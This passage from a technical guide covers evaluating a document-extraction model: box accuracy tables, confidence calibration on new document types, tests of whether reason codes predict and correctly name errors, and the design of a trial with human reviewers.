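Harikrishnan and colleagues counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true region was at least 40 percent of the area the two covered together. The table gives the percentage of fields with a correct box. The text search looks for the extracted value among the words on the page.

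| Documents | Model before training | Model after training | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as the training data | 42.1 | 85.2 | 56.5 |
| Shareholder notices | 1.9 | 58.6 | 68.6 |
| Foreign-agent filings | 42.1 | 69.9 | 66.5 |

Text search did best on the shareholder notices, where values appear on the page exactly as extracted. It fails when the extraction model changes the format, for example from "14 August 2026" to "2026-08-14". A team could try text search first and use a trained model for the fields that text search can't find.

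Box confidence didn't transfer well to new kinds of documents. At a threshold of 0.90, 96 percent of accepted boxes were right on the familiar collections but only 67 percent on the shareholder notices. Training the scorer further on about 120 labelled fields raised the AUROC of the box confidence from 0.641 to 0.905 on those notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the foreign-agent filings. The study didn't test whether reviewers who see the boxes find more errors.

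### Testing reason codes

A team can't sort a queue by reason codes until it knows how often each one accompanies an error. It needs the same kind of outcomes as for a confidence number, including a random sample of records marked `none_found`. Suppose clerks check 1,000 invented totals:

| Code | Records | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `none_found` | 760 | 58 | 7.6% |
| `conflicting_values` | 80 | 40 | 50% |
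| `illegible_source` | 130 | 78 | 60% |
| `no_basis_to_judge` | 30 | 24 | 80% |

The team can now convert each code into a probability that the value is right, such as 0.92 for `none_found` and 0.40 for `illegible_source`. Used as scores, these probabilities have an AUROC of 0.80 on the same records. Rare codes need more checks. For example, `no_basis_to_judge` had 24 errors in 30 records, so its true error rate could be anywhere from 63 to 90 percent.

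The table would also show whether the model attaches the same code to almost every total. If 950 of the 1,000 totals had the code `illegible_source`, its error rate would be close to the overall 20 percent, so the code would be useless for choosing which records to check.

A code can have a high error rate and still name the wrong cause. To test this, reviewers who can't see the code should choose one themselves from the same list. Raw agreement is misleading when most records have no problem, so the team should correct for agreement by chance:

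κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the model and the reviewers agree on 85 percent of records but would agree on 65 percent by chance, κ is 0.57. The team should also report agreement for each code, because the remedies differ in cost.

#### Removing the named cause

If the code names what caused the doubt, removing that cause should remove the code:

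| Code | Change to the document | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| `illegible_source` | Replace the smudged digit with a clean one | The code disappears |
| `conflicting_values` | Delete one of the totals | The code disappears and the model returns the remaining total |
| `not_in_document` | Print an order number on the page | The model extracts it |

The test needs a control, such as deleting an unrelated line of the same length, which should leave the code unchanged. It also needs several runs of each version, because the code can vary between runs on an unchanged page. If the model still writes `illegible_source` after the smudge is removed, something other than the smudge is producing the code.

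#### A trial with reviewers

Even accurate codes may not help the clerks. A team can test this by randomly assigning held records to different displays, for example the value alone, the value with a calibrated probability, the value with a code, and the value with a code and a cropped image of the passage. It should measure the share of wrong values clerks correct, the share of right values they change by mistake, and the time per record.

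Such a trial needs about 290 wrong values per display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 70 to 80 percent in the share of errors that clerks catch. It needs more if each clerk handles many of the wrong values. At an error rate of 20 percent, 290 wrong values means about 1,450 records per display. Planting known errors in copies of old invoices takes fewer records, as long as the planted errors resemble those the model makes. Some planted errors should carry the code `none_found`, because clerks who get used to helpful reasons may look less carefully at a record without one.
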